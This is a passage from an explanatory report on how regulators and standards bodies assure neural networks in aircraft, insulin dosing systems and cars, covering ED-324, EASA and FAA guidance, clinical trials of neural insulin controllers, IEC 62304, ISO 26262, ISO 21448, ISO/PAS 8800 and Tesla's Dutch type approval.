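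SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation to the FAA, describes the first issue of the standard as covering networks that are trained by supervised learning and do not change in use, in aircraft and air traffic management, up to Level C. A developer cannot use the standard if the safety assessment gives a higher level. The committee describes this limit as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee's members, who include the regulators, have not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B. The limit therefore reflects a lack of consensus about what evidence would be enough, rather than a finding that such evidence cannot exist.

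The standard is late. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. As of December 2026, the committee's EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date at the end of the month. A report with worked use cases and another on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in mid-2027.

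The delay matters to EASA, which wanted the standard in time for its own rules. Those rules respond to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. EASA's proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics, and apply to systems that assist people or work with them. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety and to extend to more areas of aviation later. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas.

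EASA sorts AI systems by the role they leave to people, which is a separate scale from the assurance levels. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems may act with little or no human involvement. EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to Level 3 in June, and to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. The various documents stand as follows:

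| Document | Scope | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Offline supervised learning, up to DAL C | Draft; publication planned for 31 December |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | AI Levels 1 and 2; no items at DAL A or B | Published in March 2024 as guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Adds AI Level 3 and further techniques | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
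| NPA 2025-07 | General rules for AI Levels 1 and 2 | Proposed on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's responses were still pending in September |
| FAA roadmap | Principles, without detailed rules | First version published in 2024 |

Until binding rules exist, EASA can approve individual products through special conditions, which it agrees with each applicant based on its concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA (2026) mentioned none in an overview of its AI work presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September.

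### Evidence about the process or about the finished network

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules, and Recommended Cruise Level is its leading example. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency tells developers to use existing safety methods unless these are clearly inadequate, and to begin with low-criticality functions. It also distinguishes "learned" AI, which is frozen before installation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, and will start with the learned kind.

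The FAA also objects to the emphasis of the draft standard. In its view, ED-324 has too much to say about how developers should build a network and too little about how to evaluate the network that ends up on the aircraft. At meetings with industry, the agency has described six characteristics that it expects applicants to turn into requirements and then support with evidence:

- precision: how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data
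- behaviour: what the network does inside its operational design domain, and what it does outside
- expected error: a statistical measure of how wrong its predictions will be
- level of confidence: a statistical measure of how good the calculated output is
- sensitivity: how much the output changes when an input changes slightly
- data completeness: whether the data cover all valid inputs

Sensitivity is easy to work out for the two-neuron network discussed earlier. When only its first neuron is on, the output is y = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1, so raising x₁ by 0.1 raises y by 0.2. For a larger network, a developer can measure sensitivity at many points or use a verification tool to prove a limit on it across a range of inputs.

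This emphasis on the finished product departs from DO-178C, but it suits neural networks in one way, because a well-documented training run can still produce a bad network. How far developers can rely on it depends on the network's inputs. A developer of an ACAS Xu network with five inputs can prove properties over whole ranges or check every point on a grid, and hardly needs to know how the training went. A developer of a sign reader can only test a sample of images. Those results are useful only if the sample represents what the aircraft will encounter, so for networks that process images, evidence about the finished product depends on evidence about how the developers collected and selected the data.

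If the two authorities end up with different requirements, a company that wants to sell in both markets may have to assemble two sets of evidence for the same network. Bezzecchi and colleagues think this could make such products uneconomic, and they recommend joint pilot projects and mutual recognition under the existing safety agreement between the United States and the European Union.

### An argument for a network at Level A

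The draft standard stops at Level C, but the FAA has paid for research on Level A. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. The researchers are from GE's aerospace and energy businesses, and their report does not represent FAA policy. They assumed Level A because wrong steering at that moment could be catastrophic and because they wanted a demanding test for their method.

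Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, feed three separate units. Each unit contains a filter, which should block images unlike the training data, and a neural network. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. The flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route, compares the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

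The method uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as the basis for an alternative to existing standards. A developer does not have to meet a long list of objectives, but has to show that the product has three properties:

- Intent: the behaviour that the developers have defined is what the people who need the system want, correctly and completely.
- Correctness: the product does what the developers have defined, under foreseeable operating conditions.
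- Innocuity: any part of the product that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

Under the approach of Paul and colleagues, conventional parts of the aircraft would still go through DO-178C and related standards. For each property of the network component, they wrote a structured argument consisting of a claim and the premises that would justify it. For Intent, the premises concern the requirements and the training data, which must suit the foreseeable operating conditions. For Correctness, they concern the training and a final check on separate data. The people who carry out the check must not use the training data, and the developers must not see the data used for the check. The runway-sign study would not meet this condition, because its researchers improved the network in response to the test results.

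Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a network, because nobody can identify which parts its requirements do not call for. Paul and colleagues therefore analysed failures instead of parts. The developers list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, and show that a requirement on the network or on a later component deals with each one. If the list is complete and the requirements work, no part of the network can cause an unacceptable outcome.

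The list has to include ordinary mistakes, because a network that works with images will sometimes give a wrong answer for a normal image, and nothing inside the unit can detect the error. The design therefore has three units, and the flight management system must announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row.

That requirement leaves gaps. If two units make the same mistake, the three results do not all disagree, so the system announces nothing. Unlike the Munich and NASA researchers, Paul and colleagues do not require the three networks to differ from one another. They also want the design to work without a human supervisor, in which case an announcement helps only if another system acts on it. They describe the redundancy as a simple illustration and say other solutions are possible.

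The argument for Innocuity also depends on a complete list of failures. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove mathematically for real-world systems, and that their list for this aircraft is incomplete. Their sample requirements are also unfinished. One requires the network to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway but doesn't specify how accurately.

The premises also lack evidence. The network is an existing research model that reduces each image to 128 grey values. Its creators trained it on about 179,000 simulated images of a single runway, all from a camera on the right wing, although the design calls for cameras in three places. On test images, its average squared error was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. Paul and colleagues offer the argument as a template and leave it to the developers of a real system to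 break down each premise and find evidence for it. They do not claim that this network is fit for Level A.

A Level A approval would depend on answers to several questions they leave open. They ask how to define an abnormal image precisely enough to build the filter, how to test whether data represent a complex environment, how to detect a network's failures while the aircraft is moving, and how to give a network a failure probability, as engineers do for a conventional sensor. Even if the network had made no unacceptable error on the 26,396 test images, and the images were independent samples of real landings, the 3/n rule would limit the error rate only to about 1 in 8,800 images. Safety engineers conventionally require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The three-unit design would have to make up the difference, and it can do so only to the extent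 that the units fail independently.

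## Insulin dosing algorithms copied into neural networks

Researchers at the University of Virginia (UVA) have let neural networks dose insulin for people in supervised trials. An overdose of insulin can kill, so this function is much more critical than suggesting a cruising altitude. But the networks copy a conventional algorithm, much as the ACAS Xu networks copy a table, so engineers can calculate the right answer for any situation and compare it with the network's output. Medical regulators also ask for trials on the people who would use the device, a kind of evidence with no close counterpart in the approval of avionics software.

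### How the original algorithm chooses a dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose and a pump delivers it, and the cycle repeats every five minutes. The aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Doctors judge a system largely by its time in range, the share of time that glucose stays between those limits. Low glucose is a more urgent danger than high glucose because it can cause seizures and loss of consciousness. Insulin keeps working for hours, and a dose that turns out to be too large can't be removed from the body.

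UVA's algorithm uses model predictive control (MPC). It contains a mathematical model of how insulin and glucose interact in the body. In each cycle, it predicts how different series of future doses would affect glucose and searches for the series that minimizes its objective function. The pump delivers only the first dose of that series, because the algorithm will have a new measurement before the second is due.

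*Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (Castillo, Pryor and colleagues, 2025) gives the full function that the dosing algorithm minimizes. Its value rises when predicted glucose strays from a path back to 120 mg/dL, when predicted glucose falls below 70 mg/dL, and when the algorithm uses more insulin. Doses cannot be negative or exceed a maximum, and the change in dose from one step to the next is limited. High glucose is weighted less when a lot of earlier insulin is still active, so the algorithm responds strongly at the start of a meal and less strongly later.

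A simplified version with invented numbers plans a single dose. Suppose glucose will reach G without more insulin, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 40 mg/dL. The cost of a dose of u units is

(G − 40u − 120)² + 400u²

and it is lowest at u = 0.02 × (G − 120). If G is 180, the dose is 1.2 units, which brings glucose down to 132. Without the second term, the algorithm would give 1.5 units and aim for exactly 120. If doses must also lie between 0 and 1 unit, the rule is zero up to a G of 120, then a rising line, then 1 unit from 170 upwards. Two ReLU neurons reproduce this rule exactly:

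u = max(0, 0.02(G − 120)) − max(0, 0.02(G − 170))

For a G of 180, this gives 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 unit, the maximum. When the model is linear and the cost function is quadratic, the exact solution of a full MPC problem also consists of such linear pieces, often far too many to store in a small device. A ReLU network is also made of linear pieces and can approximate the solution with a modest number of weights.

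### What the copy saves and what it loses

Engineers cannot store the exact solution, so they normally run a solver, a program that improves its answer over many rounds. Castillo and colleagues say a solver for UVA's algorithm must repeatedly solve a system of 168 equations and needs at least 110 kilobytes of working memory. A pump is small, and its processor shares a battery with the motor and the radio. The number of rounds varies with the situation, which makes battery use hard to predict.

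Their network has 24 layers of 16 neurons. Its weights take up 41 kilobytes, it can run in about 1 kilobyte of working memory, and it performs the same few dozen small matrix multiplications for every dose. Castillo and colleagues found that MPC took 180 times as long to compute as the network. In the clinical trial described below, it took only six times as long, so the ratio evidently depends on the implementation and on what the researchers timed.

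An engineer can read the target, the penalties and the limits in the original algorithm's formulas. The network contains none of these as separate parts. A few lines of ordinary code can restore the limits on a single dose by cutting off anything outside them, but a similar patch can't restore the penalty for predicted low glucose, because that penalty affects the dose in every situation where glucose might fall.

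Solvers also come with proofs that their answer lies within a known tolerance of the ideal one. Castillo and colleagues say that regulators trust solvers partly because of these proofs, and that a network needs something similar. They propose certifying the training data.

They connected the original algorithm to UVA's diabetes simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved, and simulated 4.5 million days for 100 virtual patients. With one dose every five minutes, this gave about 1.3 billion examples. Many were near-duplicates from ordinary situations, and training on them all would have made the network accurate in those situations but poor in rare ones. A filter therefore kept an example only if its patient state or dose differed enough from those of every example already kept. Comparing doses as well as states kept more examples where a small change in the patient's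 state calls for a large change in insulin. At the filter's coarsest setting, including the dose increased the data set from 11.7 to 21.8 million examples, but reduced the largest dose difference between a kept example and its discarded neighbours by a factor of 47. Networks trained on filtered data were about four times as accurate as those trained on raw data.

Good data alone do not limit the network's error. For a patient state x and the nearest training example x′, the error obeys

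|MPC(x) − NN(x)| ≤ |MPC(x) − MPC(x′)| + |MPC(x′) − NN(x′)| + |NN(x′) − NN(x)|.

The filter controls the first term on the right, and a developer can measure the second for every training example. The third is how much the network's output changes between the two states, and only an analysis of the network can put an upper bound on it. Castillo and colleagues recommend testing on a finer data set than the one used for training, which samples the error between training examples but does not bound it. A proof of a bound may well be feasible, because the network has 384 neurons and eight inputs, which makes it not much larger than one of the ACAS Xu networks.

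The data are also only as complete as the simulator. Castillo and colleagues treat the data set as complete once new simulations add almost nothing. Their filter rejects examples that resemble those already in the set. It rejected 98% of the last examples at its coarsest setting but 76% at its finest, where about a quarter were still new. The simulated disturbances they list include meals, exercise and changes in insulin sensitivity, but not a blocked infusion tube or a faulty glucose sensor, both of which will occur when pumps are in use.

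### Two small trials

The FDA granted two of these networks an Investigational Device Exemption, which permits tests on people but not sales. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the two randomised trials of neural copies. In the first, Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at UVA tested a network called the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas. The second tested a much smaller network in AIDANET, a UVA system designed to work without information about meals. Some of the second trial's results come from the published abstract of *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025).

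| | Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas | AIDANET pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 15 adults | 6 adults |
| Time on the network | 20 hours each, in a hotel | 7 days each, in everyday life |
| Comparison | The original MPC algorithm, for 20 hours | Participants' usual automated systems, for 7 days |
| Time in range | 86.1%, against 87.3% | 66.4%, against 63.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.9%, against 1.8% | 1.6%, against 0.9% |
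| Average glucose (mg/dL) | 130, against 132 | 161, against 168 |
| Difference from the original's doses | 0.031 units per hour on average | Less than 0.032 units per command in 99% of cases |
| Saving | 1.4 milliseconds per dose instead of 8.3 | About 11 kilobytes instead of 3,500 |

The first trial is the better test of the copy, because each participant used both the network and the original, in random order. The difference in time in range was about 14 minutes in 20 hours, and roughly half that after adjustment for starting glucose. The researchers obtained the average dose difference by running both algorithms in the background on the same inputs. Without that check, similar glucose levels would be weak evidence that the copy is accurate, because feedback hides small errors. If the network gives slightly too little insulin, glucose rises and the next dose makes up for it.

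Feedback cannot correct a single large overdose, and an average reveals little about the largest error. The AIDANET figures are more informative about large errors. They show that 1% of commands differed from the original algorithm's by more than 0.032 units, which is about three a day if the system issues a command every five minutes. The researchers found no differences while glucose was below 70 mg/dL. This offers limited reassurance, because an algorithm would normally give little or no insulin at that point, and the dose that causes low glucose comes earlier, when glucose is still normal.

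The AIDANET pilot compared the whole system with other products, so its glucose results do not show what the compression changed. Six participants also tried two ways of announcing meals, for one day each. Time in range was 70.5% with a simplified announcement and 57.1% with full carbohydrate counting, but in such a small, short test the difference may come from what they happened to eat.

Neither trial had any serious adverse events, but both were too short to show that such events are rare. The 15 participants in the first trial spent a total of 12.5 days on the network. If serious events occur at random, the 3/n rule introduced for the sign reader puts the upper limit on their true rate at about one every four days. The pilot's 42 days at home lower that limit to one every two weeks. The true rates are probably far lower, but the trials cannot establish that. For automated insulin delivery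 in general, the review *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* cites an analysis of 65 randomised trials with 3,623 participants. Some of this evidence applies to a copy if it reproduces the doses of an algorithm that has been tested in large trials, so the dose comparison is more important than the glucose results.

Larger trials of AIDANET have begun. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AIDANET At Home Study* describes one with 40 adults, who spend three four-week phases on AIDANET and one on a commercial system. The trial started in September 2025, and a copy of the registry entry on Tundra Space gives July 2026 as the expected end. The entry does not specify whether participants use the 11-kilobyte network, so a good result may not be evidence for the copy. Rodrigues and colleagues searched for randomised trials up to 24 July 2026 and found no other trials of a neural copy. Neither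 network appears to have received marketing clearance.

### Safety layers around the network

Much of the protection in the pilot came from people. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)*, participants first used the system in a hotel and then at home under remote monitoring. Each needed a companion who lived with them or within about 30 minutes and knew the emergency procedures. The researchers excluded anyone who had lost consciousness or had a seizure from low glucose in the past year. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the results come from people at lower risk and under closer watch than ordinary users.

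A product needs protection that works without a study team. Rodrigues and colleagues report that Kovatchev and colleagues themselves call for safety supervision outside the network. The simplest safeguard is an ordinary program that checks each dose before the pump delivers it. Suppose this program limits every dose to 0.2 units, and each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, as in the earlier example. If a faulty network always output the maximum, the pump would still deliver 2.4 units in an hour, enough to bring glucose from 150 down to 54. The program must therefore also add up the insulin that is still active and stop delivery when the total is too high for the current glucose level. All this can fit in a page of code that engineers can read and test line by line.

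*GlucOS* (2024) presents an insulin delivery system built on this division. Its designers separated critical from non-critical components, kept the system simple and proved the most critical parts correct, so the rest could include any prediction algorithm, even a neural network. They also considered malicious machine learning, which would not be detectable from an average dose difference.

A developer can instead try to prove that the network itself is safe. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) did this for a network that doses an antibiotic. They proved a property of its inputs and outputs which implies that automated dosing never raises the drug above its safe level, however long treatment lasts. Like the aircraft control envelopes described earlier, the proof depends on a model, in this case of how the body absorbs and clears the drug. Insulin is harder because meals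 and exercise change glucose independently of the dose. Sirman and colleagues note that neural controllers in healthcare remain largely unverified.

### What the software standard asks

IEC 62304, the main international standard for medical device software, sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause, after accounting for protection outside the software. Software is Class A if it cannot lead to an unacceptable risk of injury, Class B if it could lead to non-serious injury, and Class C if it could lead to serious injury or death. The letters run in the opposite order to the avionics levels. When determining the class, manufacturers must assume that the software will fail. An insulin dosing algorithm belongs in Class C unless something independent of it can reliably prevent an overdose.

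In Class C, the manufacturer divides the software into units, then writes and verifies a detailed design for each. Like a low-level requirement in DO-178C, the design must be detailed enough to code from. The manufacturer then checks each finished unit against acceptance criteria, such as those for data flow, fault handling and the initial values of variables. A neural network can meet these requirements even if its logic is unreadable. A unit is whatever the manufacturer chooses not to divide further, and the consultancy Johner Institute criticises the standard for requiring a detailed design of something that by definition has no smaller parts. A manufacturer could declare the whole network a single unit and submit its layer sizes and weights as the design. A programmer could implement the network perfectly from that document, but it would not explain why the network recommends a particular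 dose.

A neural network can meet IEC 62304 more easily than DO-178C, because IEC 62304 requires traceability between requirements, tests and risk controls but not down to individual lines of code, and it prescribes no measure of structural coverage. The manufacturer of a neural copy also has an obvious acceptance criterion, which is that the network's dose must stay within a stated distance of the original algorithm's dose.

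The standard has a larger gap in its coverage of training. It applies to software that is part of a medical device or is itself a medical device. *Challenges at the Intersection of Medical Device Software and Machine Learning*, an article by NSF, a consultancy that advises manufacturers, points out that this excludes the programs that prepare data and train a network. In the UVA case, those programs include the filter and the training code, and a mistake in either could affect every dose.

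The second edition will not close this gap soon. According to Johner Institute, the committee received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and was preparing another draft in July 2026. It expects a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. The new edition is meant to replace the classes with levels of rigour, although a German committee is discussing how manufacturers could keep Classes B and C within them. Until the new edition is published, the 2006 text with its 2015 amendment remains in use.

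### What regulators ask about the device

In the United States, a neural dosing algorithm would most likely count as an automated glycemic controller, a category the FDA created in 2019. The special controls for this category require manufacturers to supply clinical data that represent the intended users, show that people can operate the device safely, secure its communication with the sensor and pump, and keep treatment safe when that communication fails. None of these requirements depends on whether a reviewer can read the algorithm.

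A manufacturer could also argue that its neural copy is equivalent to a product already on the market. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) confirms that a device with AI can be substantially equivalent to one without it, but both must have the same intended use, and the AI must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The second condition is the difficult one because, although the copy has the same glucose targets and hazards as the original, a reviewer could reasonably ask what the network does in states that the simulator never produced. That question does not arise in the same way for a solver with a proven tolerance.

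The draft also recommends that an application include a risk assessment, descriptions of the data, the model and the model's development, validation results, and plans for monitoring performance. It discusses transparency mostly as information for users, such as a short summary of the model, rather than as readable internal logic. Its recommendations would not be binding even in a final version.

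ISO/TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026), a technical specification published in June, explains how to apply ISO 14971, the general standard for medical device risk management, to devices that use machine learning. Under ISO 14971, manufacturers identify hazards, introduce controls and verify that the controls work. The specification excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, but it covers a small dosing network.

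These rules are based mainly on process, risk control and clinical performance, but readability still matters indirectly. NSF observes that manufacturers of conventional devices may experiment informally and document only the final design, because reviewers can understand the finished product. Reviewers cannot understand a finished network in the same way, so NSF advises manufacturers to record how they chose the data, which models they tried and how they compared them. Manufacturers could avoid some of that work with a readable controller. Clinical trials do not make the records unnecessary, because even the 40-person study is too small to reveal rare overdoses. Evidence that the controller prevents rare overdoses has to come from dose comparisons, proofs and the safety program around the network. Reviewers do need to understand that program, because it has to work when the network fails.

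A significant change to a device normally requires a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued as final guidance in August 2025, lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices submit planned changes in advance. The plan describes each change, the method for developing and validating it, and its likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A company could use this route to retrain a dosing network on data from the people who wear the device. But once the network is supposed to dose better than the original algorithm, the company can no longer validate it by comparing its doses with the original's, and would need clinical evidence instead.

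## ISO 26262 and neural networks that drive cars

A network that doses insulin can copy an algorithm that doctors already trust, but nobody has an algorithm that gives the right steering angle for every camera image. Engineers therefore cannot approve a driving network by comparing it with an original. They would normally apply ISO 26262, *Road vehicles – Functional safety*, a standard published in 2011, with a second edition in 2018. It covers harm from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. It is not law, but carmakers commonly require their suppliers to follow it.

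### Rating one hazard

ISO 26262 sets the rigour of development by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The letters run in the opposite order to the avionics levels, so ASIL D is the strictest and ASIL A the mildest. Hazards below A get the label QM, for quality management, and need no special safety process. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

- severity, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (injuries that people may not survive)
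- exposure, from E1 (a very rare driving situation) to E4 (one that takes up more than a tenth of driving time)
- controllability, from C1 (at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm) to C3 (fewer than 90% could)

The standard combines the ratings in a table, but adding the three digits gives the same result. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM.

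Suppose a steering system can suddenly turn a car into the oncoming lane at 80 km/h on a country road. A head-on collision can kill (S3), people drive on such roads all the time (E4), and few drivers could correct the turn in time (C3). The ratings add up to 10, so the requirement to prevent this gets ASIL D. Now suppose the designers limit the steering force so that the car only drifts, and practically every driver can pull it back. The controllability rating falls to C1 and the requirement to ASIL B. The lower ASIL relies on drivers for part of the car's safety, so it is correct only if they keep paying attention.

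### What Part 6 recommends for a software unit

Part 6 of the standard covers software. It lists methods in tables and marks each one as highly recommended, recommended or neither for each ASIL. Developers may substitute an unlisted method if they can justify it. Many of the methods concern the software unit, the smallest piece of a program that developers test separately. The following table shows some of them, with the recommendation levels from the 2018 edition.

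| Method for a software unit | Highly recommended at | What it means for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| A language subset that leaves out error-prone features | A to D | Applies only to the short program that runs the network |
| One entry and one exit point per function | A to D | The same |
| No hidden data flow or control flow | B to D | The program complies, but readers still cannot follow the reasoning |
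| Walk-through: the programmer leads colleagues through the code | A | Nobody can explain the weights step by step |
| Inspection: a more formal review | B to D | The same |
| Tests at boundary values | B to D | Keeps its meaning where the inputs have clear boundaries |
| Fault injection: deliberately causing errors | D | Keeps its meaning; testers can alter weights |
| Statement coverage | A and B | Easy to reach and uninformative |
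| Branch coverage | B to D | The same |
| MC/DC | D | The same |

A neural network can comply with the rule against hidden data flow without gaining anything from it. The rule is useful in ordinary code because a function might change a value that another function reads, and a reviewer who looks at either function alone would miss the connection. A network hides no connections, since every number passes through a visible multiplication, but a reviewer who can see them all still does not know what any of them is for.

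The standard's tables also list formal verification, as recommended but not highly recommended at ASIL C and D. A proof like those for the ACAS Xu networks would therefore count. But formal verification is of little use for a camera network as long as nobody can write down the property to prove.

### The count from 2017

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 software techniques in Part 6 of the standard's first edition, of which 34 apply to units and 41 to the architecture, the way units fit together. They sorted the 34 unit techniques into those that work unchanged for a learned component, those that engineers would have to adapt, and those that make no sense for one.

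About 40% of the 34 techniques, or roughly 14, fell into the last group. One is the ban on using a variable name more than once, since a trained model has no variable names in this sense. Walk-throughs needed adapting. Most of the techniques that worked unchanged treat the component as a black box, so they don't depend on what is inside it. A large share of the highly recommended techniques also carried over, but mostly at the lower ASILs, where they matter least.

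The count depends as much on the wording of the standard as on safety. Salay and colleagues point out that Part 6 favours languages such as C, and that programs in other mature styles would also have trouble meeting it. They propose that the standard state the purpose of each technique, such as making code clearer to reviewers, and let developers choose how to achieve it. The count is also based on the assumption that developers use machine learning only inside single units and connect these with ordinary code.

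That assumption fails for an end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into driving commands without separate units for finding lanes, recognising other cars and planning a path. Parts of the network may seem to do these jobs, but they can change arbitrarily when engineers retrain it on slightly different data. Salay and colleagues therefore advised that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only in individual components.

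They did not want to ban learning altogether, because they thought it might be the only workable approach for functions without a complete specification, such as recognising pedestrians. They suggested partial specifications, such as a rule that rejects any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall, along with requirements for the training data and some form of redundancy. A longer follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapts every requirement in Part 6 for supervised learning and adds new ones to fill gaps.

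The second edition of ISO 26262 adopted none of this. It added parts on semiconductors and motorcycles and kept the code-oriented tables. The changes came in separate documents.

### Harm without a fault

A driver assistance system can cause a crash even when every part works as designed. A camera network may fail to recognise a person carrying a large umbrella, or a driver may stop watching the road because the system has performed well for months. ISO 26262 defines hazards as arising from malfunctioning behaviour, so it does little to address either case. Salay and colleagues asked for a broader definition that included a driver's misplaced trust.

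ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, fills this gap by covering the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Developers who follow it look for weaknesses in the specification or in the system's performance, and for the triggering conditions that make those weaknesses dangerous. In the umbrella example, the weakness is poor recognition of unusual outlines, and the triggering condition is rain in a street with pedestrians.

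Under the standard, developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Developers can address known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting where it operates. They can only search for unknown ones, by driving, simulating and analysing, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. By the 3/n rule, a developer who wants to show that unknown hazards cause fewer than one serious event in 100 million kilometres must drive 300 million kilometres without such an event.

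ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI element itself. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard and with less agreement behind it. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the element, specify and check the data, choose protective measures in the architecture, test the trained model, monitor it after release, and combine the evidence in an assurance argument. ISO 26262 still covers ordinary hardware and software faults, while ISO/PAS 8800 extends the approach of ISO 21448 to wrong outputs from a model that is working as trained. Like EASA's learning assurance, ISO/PAS 8800 emphasizes data, but it has no counterpart to EASA's exclusion of the highest levels. It also sets no general minimum accuracy for networks.

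Much of what Salay and colleagues asked for in 2017 has since been published, including the broader view of hazards and the requirements for training data. Their advice against end-to-end networks has not become a rule.

### Leaving the high level with a checker

Since 2011, ISO 26262 has also allowed ASIL decomposition, in which engineers split one safety requirement between two parts of a system so that at least one part can carry a lower level. An ASIL D requirement can become two requirements at B, or one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. Each part must meet the original requirement by itself, and the parts must be independent enough that no single cause can make both fail.

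The split into D and QM is attractive for a neural network because a small conventional checker takes on all the ASIL D requirements, and the network needs only ordinary quality management. The runway-sign researchers divided the safety requirements between two networks. Here, nearly all of them fall on code that people can read, as in the insulin system, where a short program limits the doses.

Take the requirement that a car must not hit an obstacle in its path. The network chooses the speed, and the checker brakes whenever the distance to the nearest obstacle falls below

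vt + v²/(2b),

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and b the deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, the limit is 10 + 25 = 35 metres. Programmers can write this in a few lines and apply every method in the table above to them.

The formula is easy to certify, but its input is not. If the checker takes the distance from the network's own list of obstacles and the network has missed a pedestrian, the checker does nothing. The two parts are then not independent, so the argument for the split fails. A separate radar would help, but the ASIL D requirement now covers the radar and the software that interprets it. That software has to distinguish a person from a drain cover, which is the perception problem that led engineers to use a network.

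A checker with independent sensors can still fail if its rule leaves something out. On a wet road the deceleration might be only 4 metres per second squared, and the safe distance grows to 60 metres, so a checker that assumes dry asphalt brakes too late. Braking can itself be dangerous when a lorry is close behind. A rule about obstacles ahead does not stop the car from running a red light. The network must still meet any requirement that the checker does not cover, at the full original integrity level.

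### The evidence for Tesla's system in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches. Tesla announced in 2024 that a single end-to-end network had replaced its hand-written code for driving on city streets. Tesla describes the European version as "trained on billions of kilometers of real-world driving data" (Electrek, 2026). Its design is close to the one Salay and colleagues advised against.

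In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards, for instance by investigating defects. No authority has to approve the driving software before customers use it. In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval first. A national authority examines and tests a representative vehicle, and the approval covers all vehicles of that type.

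Tesla applied in the Netherlands. The Dutch vehicle authority approved the system in April 2026 after more than 18 months of examination, and published RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* in June, after questions in parliament. Together with Electrek's account of what Tesla submitted, it gives this picture of the evidence:

| Evidence | From Tesla | From the authority |
|---|---|---|
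| Documents | Material on more than 400 requirements | An assessment of that material and of how Tesla collected its data |
| Tests | More than 4,500 track scenarios | More than 1,000 test runs; over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads |
| Driving data | At least 1.6 million km on EU roads and 13,000 rides with customers | A review of Tesla's statistics by its own data experts |
| After approval | Monthly reports instead of yearly ones | Continuing analysis, with power to impose measures |

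Most of the requirements come from *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) wrote for systems that assist a driver without replacing one. Tesla used exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law for features that do not fit existing rules. These exemptions require evidence of at least equivalent safety.

The regulation's section on audits does not mention ISO 26262. It requires the manufacturer to explain the software's outline architecture, identify the design methods and tools, and show how it "determined the realisation of the system logic". These requirements do not rule out a trained network. The section also uses "unit" in a different sense, to mean the smallest component that the audit treats as a single item, which could be a whole computer with everything running on it.

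Besides faults, auditors must confirm that the manufacturer has analysed the dangers of a system that works correctly but misunderstands its surroundings, of foreseeable misuse by drivers, and of cyberattacks. ISO 21448 covers the first two, though the regulation does not require that standard either. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system, which is a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design through to use on the road. The regulation counts a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than in manual driving under comparable conditions.

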